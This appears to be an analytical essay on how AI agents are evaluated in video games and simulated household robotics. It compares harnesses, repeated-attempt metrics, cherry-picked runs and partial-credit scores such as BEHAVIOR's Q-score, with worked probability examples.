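Voyager and SIMA 2 can both reach the milestone "wooden pickaxe", but it is evidence of more abilities in SIMA 2. Voyager's success shows that GPT-4 knew the recipe and put the steps in a workable order, while SIMA 2's also shows that the agent could recognise a tree and hit it.

Ready-made commands also leave fewer steps that can go wrong. Suppose getting a log takes 20 small movements, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The agent then gets the log in about 36% of attempts ($0.95^{20}$). If a single command replaces all 20 movements and works 95% of the time, the agent gets the log in 95% of attempts, even though its planning is no better.

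*LOLPlay*'s League of Legends agents, which have only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, are at the opposite extreme from Voyager.

Recent models still have difficulty reading the screen. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) splits an agent into a planner and an actor and asks both for the facts of the same scene in a grid puzzle. Two copies of GPT-5.6-sol disagreed about at least one fact 41.6% of the time when they looked at a screenshot, but only 2.5% of the time when they read a text description. For two copies of Claude Opus 5, the figures were 26.5% with a screenshot and 9.6% with text.

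The researchers then gave the true facts from the game to a planner and an actor from the GPT-5.6 family, and the pair's success rate rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. An evaluator whose interface supplied those facts by default would have measured the higher rate and might have wrongly concluded that the models could read the board.

### Pokémon runs and their harnesses

A harness is the software that supplies a model's observations, memory, tools and actions. Its influence is easy to see in Pokémon, a series of role-playing games in which the player explores a region, trains creatures and earns badges by beating eight gym leaders.

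In 2025, several developers had language models play these games in public. Claude Plays Pokémon gave Anthropic's model screenshots of Pokémon Red, a place to keep notes, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around the screen. Gemini Plays Pokémon gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more help. According to *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), its harness marked the tiles the character could walk on and kept a map of explored areas, which it read from the game's memory. It also had tools for finding paths. The developer changed the harness several times during the run and occasionally told the model what to do, such as to "stay on floor B3F".

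With this help, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on Pokémon Crystal, a very similar game, with only screenshots, a scratchpad for notes, and a description of the controls and objectives. The model didn't reach the first checkpoint. They attribute the difference mainly to the extra tools and information. Time may also have mattered, because the Pokémon Blue run lasted 406 hours, while they stopped runs that made too little progress.

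Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) explain in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that nobody can rank models by these runs because the developers used different games and harnesses, and some counted steps while others counted hours. GPT-5 finished its game in 6,470 steps, Gemini 3 Pro finished one in 173 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, a cave near the end.

Badges don't solve the problem, although they look like a natural sub-goal score. A player needs all eight to enter Victory Road, so Claude Opus 4.6 had a full set without having finished the game. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, also collected all eight, but after 230,000 steps it was still stuck on Victory Road's boulder puzzles. It had earlier walked past an item it needed to push boulders and had to go back for it, but the badge count didn't reflect the mistake or the recovery.

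A badge also doesn't show how many attempts the agent needed to beat the gym leader. An agent that loses returns to the nearest healing centre and can try again until it wins once, so a badge is partly evidence of persistence. Persistence is useful in a game but less so in a kitchen, where a failed attempt may break something.

As of March 2026, commercial models had finished Pokémon games with a lot of help from their harnesses, but no open-source model had. These runs predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so they are weak evidence of what the best models could do by the end of the year.

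### One game, one harness, several models

Karten and colleagues set up a contest to allow such comparisons. In its speedrunning track, agents play Pokémon Emerald from the start until they beat the first gym leader, with 15 milestones along the way. They see the screen and some facts about their team, such as its levels and health, but not the positions of obstacles or the state of puzzles. The organisers rank agents by the share of milestones reached, and then by time.

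Without a harness, the tested frontier models completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered aimlessly, repeated actions that had failed or got stuck in conversations. The organisers' own harness gave them a tool for finding paths, a way to look up game knowledge, and separate helpers for battles, puzzles and checking whether an objective was complete. A coordinating model kept the overall route plan, and the harness condensed the history when it grew too long.

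| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry that relied on a language model to play | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the organisers' harness | 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

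Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both reached all 15 milestones with this harness, so milestone scores alone don't distinguish them. Because both used the same harness, the difference in how long they took reflects the models and how well each one suited the harness.

Only a suitable harness helped. The organisers also tried three coding harnesses, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Models that could finish the route with the Pokémon harness lost track of their progress with the coding harnesses, often because they wrongly assumed they had already passed a milestone.

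Heatz, the winning team, had a language model divide the route into sub-goals and write a small program for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate those programs and improved the networks by trial and error. The language model did its work before the timed run, and the networks, which were much faster, played the game. The 40-minute result is therefore evidence about the whole method, but only weak evidence of how well the language model could have played by itself.

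### Aids switched on and off

A more direct way to measure the effect of a harness is to switch its parts on and off. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *lmgame-Bench*, did this for six games, including Tetris, Super Mario Bros. and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their harness has three kinds of aid:

- **Perception** turns the screen into text, such as "Box at (2,3)". In the grid games, the text comes directly from the game's records.
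- **Memory** supplies recent moves and written lessons from earlier mistakes.
- **Reasoning** lets the model think at length before it acts.

Without the harness, 40% of the runs by models that can process images failed to beat random play. With it, 86.7% of runs beat random play. Hu and colleagues also tested perception and memory separately on two of the games. These are the average scores for four of the models, all from 2024 or 2025:

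| Game | Model | No aids | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Sokoban | GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2048 | o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| 2048 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| 2048 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
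| 2048 | GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

In Sokoban, o4-mini quadrupled its score once it could read the positions of the boxes. Its unaided score had understated its planning ability because it could not see the board properly. GPT-4o scored zero even with both aids, so it had problems besides seeing the board. With the full harness, all nine models that reason at length made some progress, and the four that don't made none. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

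In 2048, a game about merging numbered tiles, adding memory raised GPT-4o's score by half, but only from well below the score of random play (about 100) to slightly above it.

Aids can also change which model ranks higher. In Ace Attorney, a courtroom game, the harness raised o1's score from 3 to 16, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's went from 8 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore led without the harness and o1 led with it, though each score comes from a single run.

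Some of the improvement comes from another model, OpenAI's o3, which the harness used to write the lessons in the memory aid and to describe the screen in Ace Attorney and Super Mario Bros. GPT-4o's score with these aids therefore partly measures how useful o3's help is.

### Is a bare model the right thing to test?

A model without a harness may score far below its ability. If it can barely read the screenshot it receives and cannot keep notes, a score of zero doesn't show that it is unable to plan. People who play Pokémon can look at a map and write things down, and companies that use models usually give them tools. The score with a good harness is more relevant for someone who wants to know what a model could do if its users made an effort.

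Zhang and colleagues instead test whether a model can cope with an unfamiliar game for which nobody has built special tools, so they forbid overlays and information from the game's memory, and keep three of their ten games secret. A harness with a map and a pathfinder for Pokémon would not help in those games. Their concern is supported by the fact that the programming harnesses failed in Pokémon Emerald, where the models needed tools made for that kind of game.

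Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different things. A model that plays Pokémon with a custom harness may not be able to finish an unfamiliar game unaided, and a model that scores zero without a harness may still be useful with better tools.

An evaluator can at least check that the interface doesn't make the task impossible. A *VideoGameBench* researcher completed three simple practice games through the models' interface, seeing the same frames and typing the same commands. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clicked on all ten targets in one of these games, but dragged at most one of ten markers along its path in another. Because a person could do both through the same interface, the trouble with dragging came from the models.

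### Does the game wait?

Many tests pause the game while the model thinks. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on their ten games in real time, and on three of those games with pauses. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the full benchmark and 1.6% of the paused version.

Gemini reached the first checkpoint of Kirby's Dream Land, worth 4.8% of that game, both with and without pauses, and scored nothing in the other games. Its average score was higher with pauses (1.6% over three games) than without (0.48% over ten) only because it was averaged over fewer games.

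Pausing did help two other models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which reached the same checkpoint only when the game paused for them. The other two scored zero either way, and no model reached the first checkpoint of Doom II or The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening in either version. In Zelda, the models identified the door at the bottom of the room and kept pressing "down" wherever their character stood. More time to think would not necessarily fix this. The evidence is limited to one run per game, but it suggests that slow responses were not the main obstacle for models in early 2025.

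In *LOLPlay*, where the game never pauses, a model that thinks longer has fewer chances to act. These are the results for its 36 tasks at each level of reasoning effort:

| Model | Effort | Tasks completed | Seconds per response | Responses per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 9 | 7.5 | 43.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 9 | 8.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 6 | 16.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 5 | 8.9 | 42.8 |
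| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 4 | 11.4 | 33.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 4 | 10.3 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | Low | 2 | 2.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | Medium | 1 | 3.1 | 91.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | High | 0 | 4.7 | 77.0 |

No model completed more tasks at high effort than at low effort. Delay is a plausible reason for Astra, because its responses took more than twice as long at high effort and it ran out of time in 23 of the 36 tasks. In the Warwick episode, the character died while Astra was still preparing a response.

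Delay explains the other models' results less well. Sol responded faster at high effort than at medium effort but completed the same number of tasks. DeepSeek responded fastest but performed worst, partly because it kept missing what it tried to click. In one recorded match, it spent many of its 100 responses in the shop without getting what it was trying to buy. With one run per task, a difference of one or two completed tasks may also be due to chance. *LOLPlay* therefore doesn't claim that delay caused the lower scores.

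Counting thinking time can also change which agent wins. In the Pokémon contest, the game kept running while agents thought. The team Deepest needed only 649 actions to beat the gym leader, against 1,608 for Heatz, but finished fifth because each of its actions took longer. If the game had paused while agents thought, Deepest would have had a stronger claim to first place than Heatz.

### Procedures written by people

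An agent can get some help before the test begins. In *Robo Harness*, Qu, Chen and Zhang (2026) had the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next control BEHAVIOR's simulated household robot without any robot training. The model marks points on the camera image, such as the handle of a cup, and specifies how they should line up with the gripper or another object. The harness, RoboHarness, tracks the points, converts them to positions in space and calculates the movement.

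RoboHarness had an average Q-score of 0.445 on the first ten tasks of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, with five attempts at each. The contest's winner had 0.316 on the same tasks, and the best of the other robot policies in the comparison had 0.348. RoboHarness fully completed the task in 11 of its 50 attempts.

But a person had written a prompt for each task, with a procedure for completing it and limits on what the robot should do. Qu and colleagues explain that language models often have good plans but don't allow for the robot's body, so the robot knocks things over, falls or gets stuck. The Q-score therefore measures how well the model could follow a person's plan using these tools. Running the same tasks without the written procedures would show how much of the planning it could do alone.

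The policies it beat also had help, since BEHAVIOR supplies 200 human demonstrations of each task. Writing one procedure is much less work than recording 200 demonstrations, so the result is still interesting for anyone who wants a robot to do a new chore.

A second experiment gives better evidence about the tools themselves. Three language models tried to pick up 100 different objects using RoboHarness and a general prompt, and each lifted between 68 and 86. All three did better than every trained policy in the comparison, one of which lifted 61. However, the conditions differed, since RoboHarness picked objects up from the floor while many of the trained policies worked at a table like the one they had trained on.

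### An agent that practised first

In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, the agent, GPT-6 Astra, wrote its own procedures while practising 27 BEHAVIOR tasks in a simulator before the evaluation. It could save the scene just before a difficult step, try the step, check which goal predicates were true, and restore the scene to try again. If it kept failing, it studied recordings of people doing the same step. When a method worked, it wrote down the exact commands.

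Before the evaluation, the developers froze the conversation and notes from each practice session. Each test episode began with a fresh copy of both. During the tests, Astra no longer had saved scenes or feedback about the goal. It received only the camera images, depth measurements and the robot's own state.

The developers used Astra for 14 of the 27 tasks. It averaged a Q-score of 0.639 on these, compared with 0.108 for their trained robot policy. If Astra had controlled the robot in every episode of the 14 tasks, the system's average over all 100 tasks would have risen from 0.392 to about 0.466. The submitted results reached 0.446 because the developers had time to include only 106 of the 140 Astra episodes.

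The developers' choice of tasks favours Astra. They picked tasks on which the trained policy was weak, and on which Astra had either done better in trials or could hardly do worse because the policy scored about zero. The difference of 0.53 would therefore probably be smaller over all 27 tasks, let alone all 100.

He et al. mention another Astra-based system, from SenseNova, that completed 37% of all 100 tasks using knowledge prepared from human demonstrations. With one attempt per task, the margin of error is nearly ten percentage points, but the test included the tasks that Astra was bad at.

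Some evidence suggests that Astra learned more than a fixed routine for one room. In the last two days of practice, the developers moved it to new arrangements of the same tasks and let it use only its notes on the first attempt. It succeeded in 8 of 17 of these attempts.

Better tools mattered too. At first, Astra estimated positions from the image alone and missed objects by centimetres. Using positions from the depth camera fixed this. The developers also limited the robot's speed after long movements made it fall. They report that such changes mattered more than the wording of the prompts.

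The simulation paused while Astra computed its next action. A typical episode took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the same events would have taken in real time, and cost tens of dollars. These pauses don't make the Q-score wrong, but a real pan on a stove would keep heating during them.

The same team also tried a lighter form of help, in which Sol watched the trained policy and called in Astra when the robot got stuck. On one task, two runs with this supervision averaged a Q-score of 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the policy alone. But Astra never acted in one of those runs, so its help could not have caused that run's success. The team found no improvement they could attribute to the supervision and didn't submit it.

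### Once in eight tries, or every time?

An agent that may try a task several times can be scored in different ways. Suppose it attempts each of $T$ tasks eight times, and that its chance of finishing task $t$ is $p_t$ on every attempt, whatever happened on the others. The expected share of tasks that it finishes at least once, $A_8$, and the expected share that it finishes all eight times, $E_8$, are

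$$A_8 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-(1-p_t)^8\bigr), \qquad E_8 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,8}$$

Three agents with the same average success rate can get very different results:

| Agent | Average success | At least once in eight | All eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finishes half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Finishes half the tasks 90% of the time, the others 10% | 50% | 78% | 22% |
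| Finishes every task 50% of the time | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The last agent can solve nearly every task but solves almost none reliably, so a developer and a critic could give very different descriptions of it that are both accurate.

Success in at least one attempt is a sensible measure when failed attempts matter little and the successful one can be identified. For example, a developer collecting recordings of successful behaviour for training can discard the failures. Success in every attempt matters more for a household robot, because its owner has to deal with the failures.

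Li, Zhang and colleagues ran eight attempts at each puzzle and reported the average. The average fairly summarizes a single attempt, but an average of 47.2% could come from an agent like any of the three in the table. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the fourth-placed system finished 88 of 100 tasks at least once in ten attempts but only 11 every time, which gives a better idea of the range. Each of those ten attempts had a different starting arrangement, so some of the variation may come from the arrangements rather than from luck.

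Repeated attempts can inflate sub-goal scores even more. Suppose a robot has to put three kitchen appliances in a cabinet and close the door. On one attempt it puts all three in but leaves the door open, and on another it closes the door of an empty cabinet. If the evaluator counts a sub-goal as met when any attempt meets it, the robot scores 100% without ever finishing the task.

### Picking the best runs

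He and colleagues, who came second in 2026, show how much the choice of runs can matter:

| Runs counted | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Official held-out test | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Public set, average of three rounds | 0.613 | 40.9% |
| Public set, best run for each task | 0.738 | 55.2% |
| Public set, best run for each starting arrangement | 0.891 | 79.5% |

The fair comparison is between 40.9% and 79.5%, because both use the public set. The researchers got the higher figure by keeping the best result for each starting arrangement from their earlier evaluations. They label it cherry-picked and call it an optimistic upper bound.

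Picking the best run can raise the success rate even if the robot doesn't improve. If a robot had a 40% chance of success on every arrangement, keeping the best of three runs would raise its success rate to 78% ($1-0.6^3$). In reality, some arrangements are much harder than others, and the earlier evaluations included different versions of the system. The 79.5% is therefore the share of arrangements on which at least one version succeeded at least once, not the success rate of a single robot given several tries. A developer could use it as a target for a system that chooses the right version in advance, but a robot in someone's home can't choose its best run after seeing the results.

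Averages over the whole benchmark are fairly stable if nobody selects which runs to count. Across the team's three rounds, the full success rate had a standard deviation of only one percentage point.

Scores on single tasks are much harder to reproduce. For rearranging the kitchen, Qu and colleagues list 2025 leaderboard scores of 0.300 for the winner, Robot Learning Collective, and 0.375 for Comet. When Rasouli and colleagues reran both policies, they got 0.275 and 0.200. The winner's drop is small, equal to one goal predicate over ten episodes, but Comet's is large enough to reverse their order. Comet's incomplete leaderboard evaluation may explain some of the difference.

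## When is partial credit the better measure?

A full success rate is a poor way to compare agents that almost never finish. Suppose an agent truly succeeds 2% of the time. The chance that it fails 50 independent episodes in a row is

$$(1-0.02)^{50} = 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

In more than a third of such tests, it would score zero, the same as an agent that cannot do the task. An evaluator would need 149 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

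Ranking two weak agents is also difficult. If one agent succeeds 2% of the time and another 4%, the better one finishes more episodes in only about 61% of 50-episode tests. They tie in 21% of tests, and the worse one comes out ahead in the other 18%.

Partial credit can rank weak agents much more reliably than task completion. Suppose each task requires five independent sub-goals, and each agent is equally reliable at all five. An agent that finishes 2% of its tasks then meets each sub-goal about 46% of the time, and one that finishes 4% meets each about 53% of the time. Fifty episodes give 250 sub-goal results per agent, and the better agent gets the higher sub-goal score in about 93% of such tests.

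The improvement would be smaller, or could disappear, if the agents differed on only one sub-goal. For example, if both agents put appliances in a cabinet equally well but only one ever closes the door, the appliance checks add noise to the comparison.

### The organisers' case for the Q-score

The BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks robots by Q-score because it gives credit for meaningful progress even when a robot doesn't finish a task. In the 2025 contest, 12 of the 18 teams finished fewer than 5% of the public episodes, so ranking by completed episodes alone would have depended on a handful of successes.

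But the Q-score hardly helped to distinguish the weakest teams. Five teams completed no tasks, and four of them also had a Q-score of zero. Three others had Q-scores equal to their success rates, so their robots earned almost no partial credit in failed episodes. Partial credit can only separate weak agents if they can complete some of the sub-goals.

### Steady improvement that looks sudden

Strict scoring can also hide early progress and make gradual improvement look like a breakthrough. If an agent's success rate on each of a task's ten steps rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and then 90%, the share of tasks it finishes rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and then 35%.

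Researchers have argued about this effect in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps in ability came from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that accuracy and exact-match scores jumped, while measures such as the probability of each correct token improved smoothly.

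Later work found jumps in performance that changing the metric did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different points in their training on two sets of multiple-choice exams. It scored them on accuracy and on two continuous measures, the probability they gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which measures prediction error. All three improved markedly once a model's training loss fell below a threshold. The Brier score had started to improve earlier, but it was no better than guessing until the loss reached that threshold.

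*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied models that learn to add numbers. Models trained with different random seeds fell into two clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concluded that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps in capability.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists nine scores on the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 between 7 October and 20 November 2026. Five are below 6%, and the other four are above 97%. The gaps between some of the same models are much smaller on the older ARC-AGI-2. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and Gemini 4 Argon 91.3% on that benchmark, but they scored 2.55% and 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3. The final scores alone can't show whether the newer games require an ability that only some of the models have or the scoring magnifies a modest difference.

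Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is a good reason to record which sub-goals an embodied agent reaches as it improves, because these may show earlier that it will soon finish whole tasks. It is not a reason to drop the strict score. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues objected only to treating the jumps as unpredictable, not to strict metrics as such. A robot that goes from finishing 11% of its chores to 35% has become much more useful, even if the underlying improvement was gradual.

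### When a strict failure is too harsh

An agent can fail the strict test because of something trivial. In the League of Legends task that requires a gain of at least 350 in maximum health, an agent that met every other requirement but gained only 349 would get the same strict score as one that never left its base.

Faulty checks also distort the full success rate more than the sub-goal score. Suppose a task has ten sub-goals, and each check wrongly reports a failure 2% of the time. If these errors are independent, a perfect agent would have a sub-goal score of 98% but a full success rate of only 82% ($0.98^{10}$). The more sub-goals a task has, the more likely a faulty check is to make a successful episode count as a failure.

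Partial credit doesn't help if a fault affects the whole episode. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six game environments. One of them, TextWorld, is a set of text games about cooking and finding objects that gives credit for subtasks. Google's interface often refused to let its Gemini models answer because it wrongly flagged the games as unsafe. The researchers could not complete the test and recorded 0%, a score that doesn't show how well Gemini plays.

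Even when the checks work, the two scores can favour different agents. On a test of 30 Android programming tasks, Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a pass rate of 28.0% and a "completion rate" of 82.2% in September 2026. The completion rate measures how close the runs came to a full solution. In Android Developers' November results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a higher pass rate (40.0%) but a slightly lower completion rate (80.9%).

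The margins of error on the pass rates overlap, so the test doesn't establish which model finishes more tasks. If a passed run counts as 100%, the failed runs averaged about 75% for Astra and 68% for Sonnet. A partly finished app could be valuable to a programmer willing to complete it, but much less so to someone who wanted a working one.

### Half a tidy room and half a smoke detector

Partial credit makes most sense when the parts of a goal have value on their own. A half-tidied room is roughly half as good as a tidy one, since each toy the robot puts away is one fewer for someone else to pick up. But a smoke detector mounted without a battery protects nobody, and it may even be worse than no detector because the people in the house may think they are protected.

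Many tasks combine both kinds of goal. Suppose a robot has to install four smoke detectors, each of which needs a bracket, a detector attached to it, and a working battery. That makes 12 sub-goals:

| Robot | Sub-goals met | Detectors working |
|---|---|---|
| Attaches all four but adds no batteries | 8 of 12 (67%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Installs two completely and ignores the others | 6 of 12 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

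The first robot gets the higher sub-goal score, although it has achieved nothing useful. A better partial score would be the share of detectors that work, with no partial credit for any single detector. An evaluator who wants to measure usefulness should give credit for the smallest parts that are useful by themselves. In the gift-basket task from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, that would mean counting finished baskets instead of the items in them.

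This rule is less suitable for tracking how an agent is improving. A developer whose robot has just learned to attach the bracket would want the score to show that progress, even though the detector still doesn't work.

### TextQuests counts only necessary steps

Some benchmarks try to make partial credit more meaningful by choosing the steps more carefully. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025) tested language models on 25 Infocom text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player reads a description of the surroundings and types commands to do things such as open a door. The games can take people more than 30 hours.

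The games have built-in scores, but Phan and colleagues consider these a weak guide to progress because they often reward exploration and replaying. For example, a player can complete *Moonmist* or *The Witness* without getting the maximum score.

The researchers instead labelled checkpoints that a player needs to pass to finish each game. If $P_g$ is the highest percentage of checkpoints that the model has completed at any point in game $g$, its overall score is

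$$\text{Game Progress} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{g=1}^{25} P_g$$

A model therefore can't raise its score with side quests. But a necessary step may be easy, and the formula weights it the same as a difficult puzzle in the same game.

The formula also never takes credit away. This is reasonable in TextQuests, because the software saves the game after every command and the model can return to any earlier point. A household robot can't undo a mistake that way. *MOST* (2026), a paper on robots that move around and handle objects, therefore uses a progress curve that falls if the robot undoes a milestone. It also reports the furthest point reached, how far the robot fell back from it, and for how long.

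Phan and colleagues tested 22 models, with and without the games' official hint booklets. Each model had up to 500 steps per game. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Progress, no hints | Games finished, no hints | Progress, with hints | Games finished, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 0 | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 0 | 68.0% | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 3 |
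| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 0 | 42.1% | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 0 | 7.7% | 0 |

None of the 22 models finished a game without hints, so a score that counted only finished games would have ranked GPT-5 equal to Llama 4 Scout. More time would probably not have changed that result, since GPT-5's progress without hints rose only from 37.8% to 41.2% when the researchers raised its limit to 800 steps. The models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would do.

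### BALROG weights steps by how human games ended

Counting necessary steps doesn't show how much each one matters. Paglieri and colleagues addressed this problem for NetHack, a very difficult game in which the player must fetch an amulet from deep in a dungeon and escape with it. The game's built-in score is also a poor guide, because winning scores can range from a few hundred thousand points to several million.

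The researchers used a collection of recorded human games. For each dungeon level and each experience level (a measure of the character's strength), they calculated how often players who got that far went on to win. If 1,000 players reached a certain dungeon level and 50 of them won, that level would be worth 5%. The starting levels count as 0% and winning as 100%. An agent's progress is the higher of its two values:

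$$\text{progress} = \max(p_{\text{dungeon}},\; p_{\text{experience}})$$

This scoring gives very little credit for early steps. The best single run in the 2024 tests, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Judging by the model's average over five runs, that run scored about 2.4%. Experience levels range from 1 to 30, according to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, so the same run would have earned about 10% if every level counted equally.

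OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average, at 1.57%. Seven of the 13 models tested without images scored zero, so even this measure could not rank the weakest agents. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (September 2026) still uses it as the main measure of progress in its NetHack experiments.

The weights may not carry over from people to agents. A person who reaches a deep level has usually collected equipment and learned how to survive there. An agent that just ran down every staircase could reach the same level and get the same credit with almost no chance of winning. Taking the higher of the two values makes this worse, since a weak character doesn't lower the score.

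An evaluator could avoid this problem by calculating the weights from the agent's own runs. *MileGPO* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, similarly compares the success rate of runs that reach a certain state with that of all runs. Suppose an agent finds a key in 10 of 40 runs, succeeds in 8 of those 10, and fails in all the others. Its success rate is 80% when it finds the key and 20% overall, so finding the key is an informative milestone. Opening the first door would be uninformative if the agent did that in every run.

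This approach needs some successful runs to learn from. Evaluators need partial credit most when an agent never finishes, but such an agent has no successful runs. They can use successful human games instead, provided that people and agents succeed for similar reasons.

### Does partial credit predict full success?

An evaluator may want to use a partial score as a sign that an agent will soon finish whole tasks. To test this use, the evaluator can calculate the partial score and the full success rate from one set of episodes, then run a later set. The partial score is justified for this purpose if it predicts the later success rate better than the earlier success rate does.

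Agreement with human judges is a weaker test. Ju and colleagues had people watch Claude Opus 4.6 play Minecraft and rate how well it completed each task on a five-point scale. Runs that passed every milestone averaged close to 4, and those that passed none averaged below 3. Strict and partial scoring give the same result for these runs, so the comparison doesn't show whether a run that passed half the milestones deserved half the credit.

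The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge results allow a small version of the prediction test. Five teams have both public and held-out scores, which gives ten pairs. The public Q-score correctly predicted which team would have the higher held-out success rate in nine pairs, and the public success rate did so in seven.

This favours the Q-score, but only slightly. All three of the success rate's errors involve one team, the Robot Learning Collective. The differences on the held-out test were also small. For example, the top two teams were only five completed episodes apart out of 500.

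In TextQuests, the seven models that made the most progress without hints all finished at least two games with hints, while only three of the other 15 models finished any. The strict score without hints could not have predicted this difference because it was zero for every model. However, the models played the same games both times, and the hints changed the task, so this comparison does not test whether they would later finish the games unaided.

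The closest published study, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), concerns a slightly different use of milestones. Researchers testing whether AI agents could carry out dangerous tasks sometimes start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone. If every milestone is necessary, multiplying the success rates for each milestone gives an estimate for the whole task.

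This method can detect abilities that full runs would miss. The earlier agent meets each of five sub-goals 46% of the time and finishes 2% of its tasks. If an evaluator runs it ten times from each of five prepared states, the estimated completion rate has about a 1% chance of being zero, compared with 36% for 50 full episodes.

Estimates of whole-task success based on milestones can still be wrong. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Højmark and colleagues found in 2024 that such estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. This could happen if an agent skips a milestone, for example by finding a diamond in a chest in Minecraft. The estimates can also be too high. In the ALFRED household tests, models did much better on separate steps after an expert's demonstration than on whole tasks.

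Whether a failure erases the agent's progress also matters. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that fails all ten tests at each of four milestones. They calculate how many further attempts, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt, it could make before the evaluator can no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

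By comparison, 40 failed attempts at the whole task would only show, with the same confidence, that the chance of success on a single attempt is below about 9%. The milestone tests can therefore support a much stronger conclusion, but only if the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state, which the tests don't check.

Household-robot researchers could run the prediction test on data they already have. A team that has run each task ten times could use the Q-score from the first five episodes to predict full success in the other five, then do the same with the success rate. Testing each task separately would also show where partial credit is misleading, such as on a task where the robot always puts the appliances away but never closes the door.
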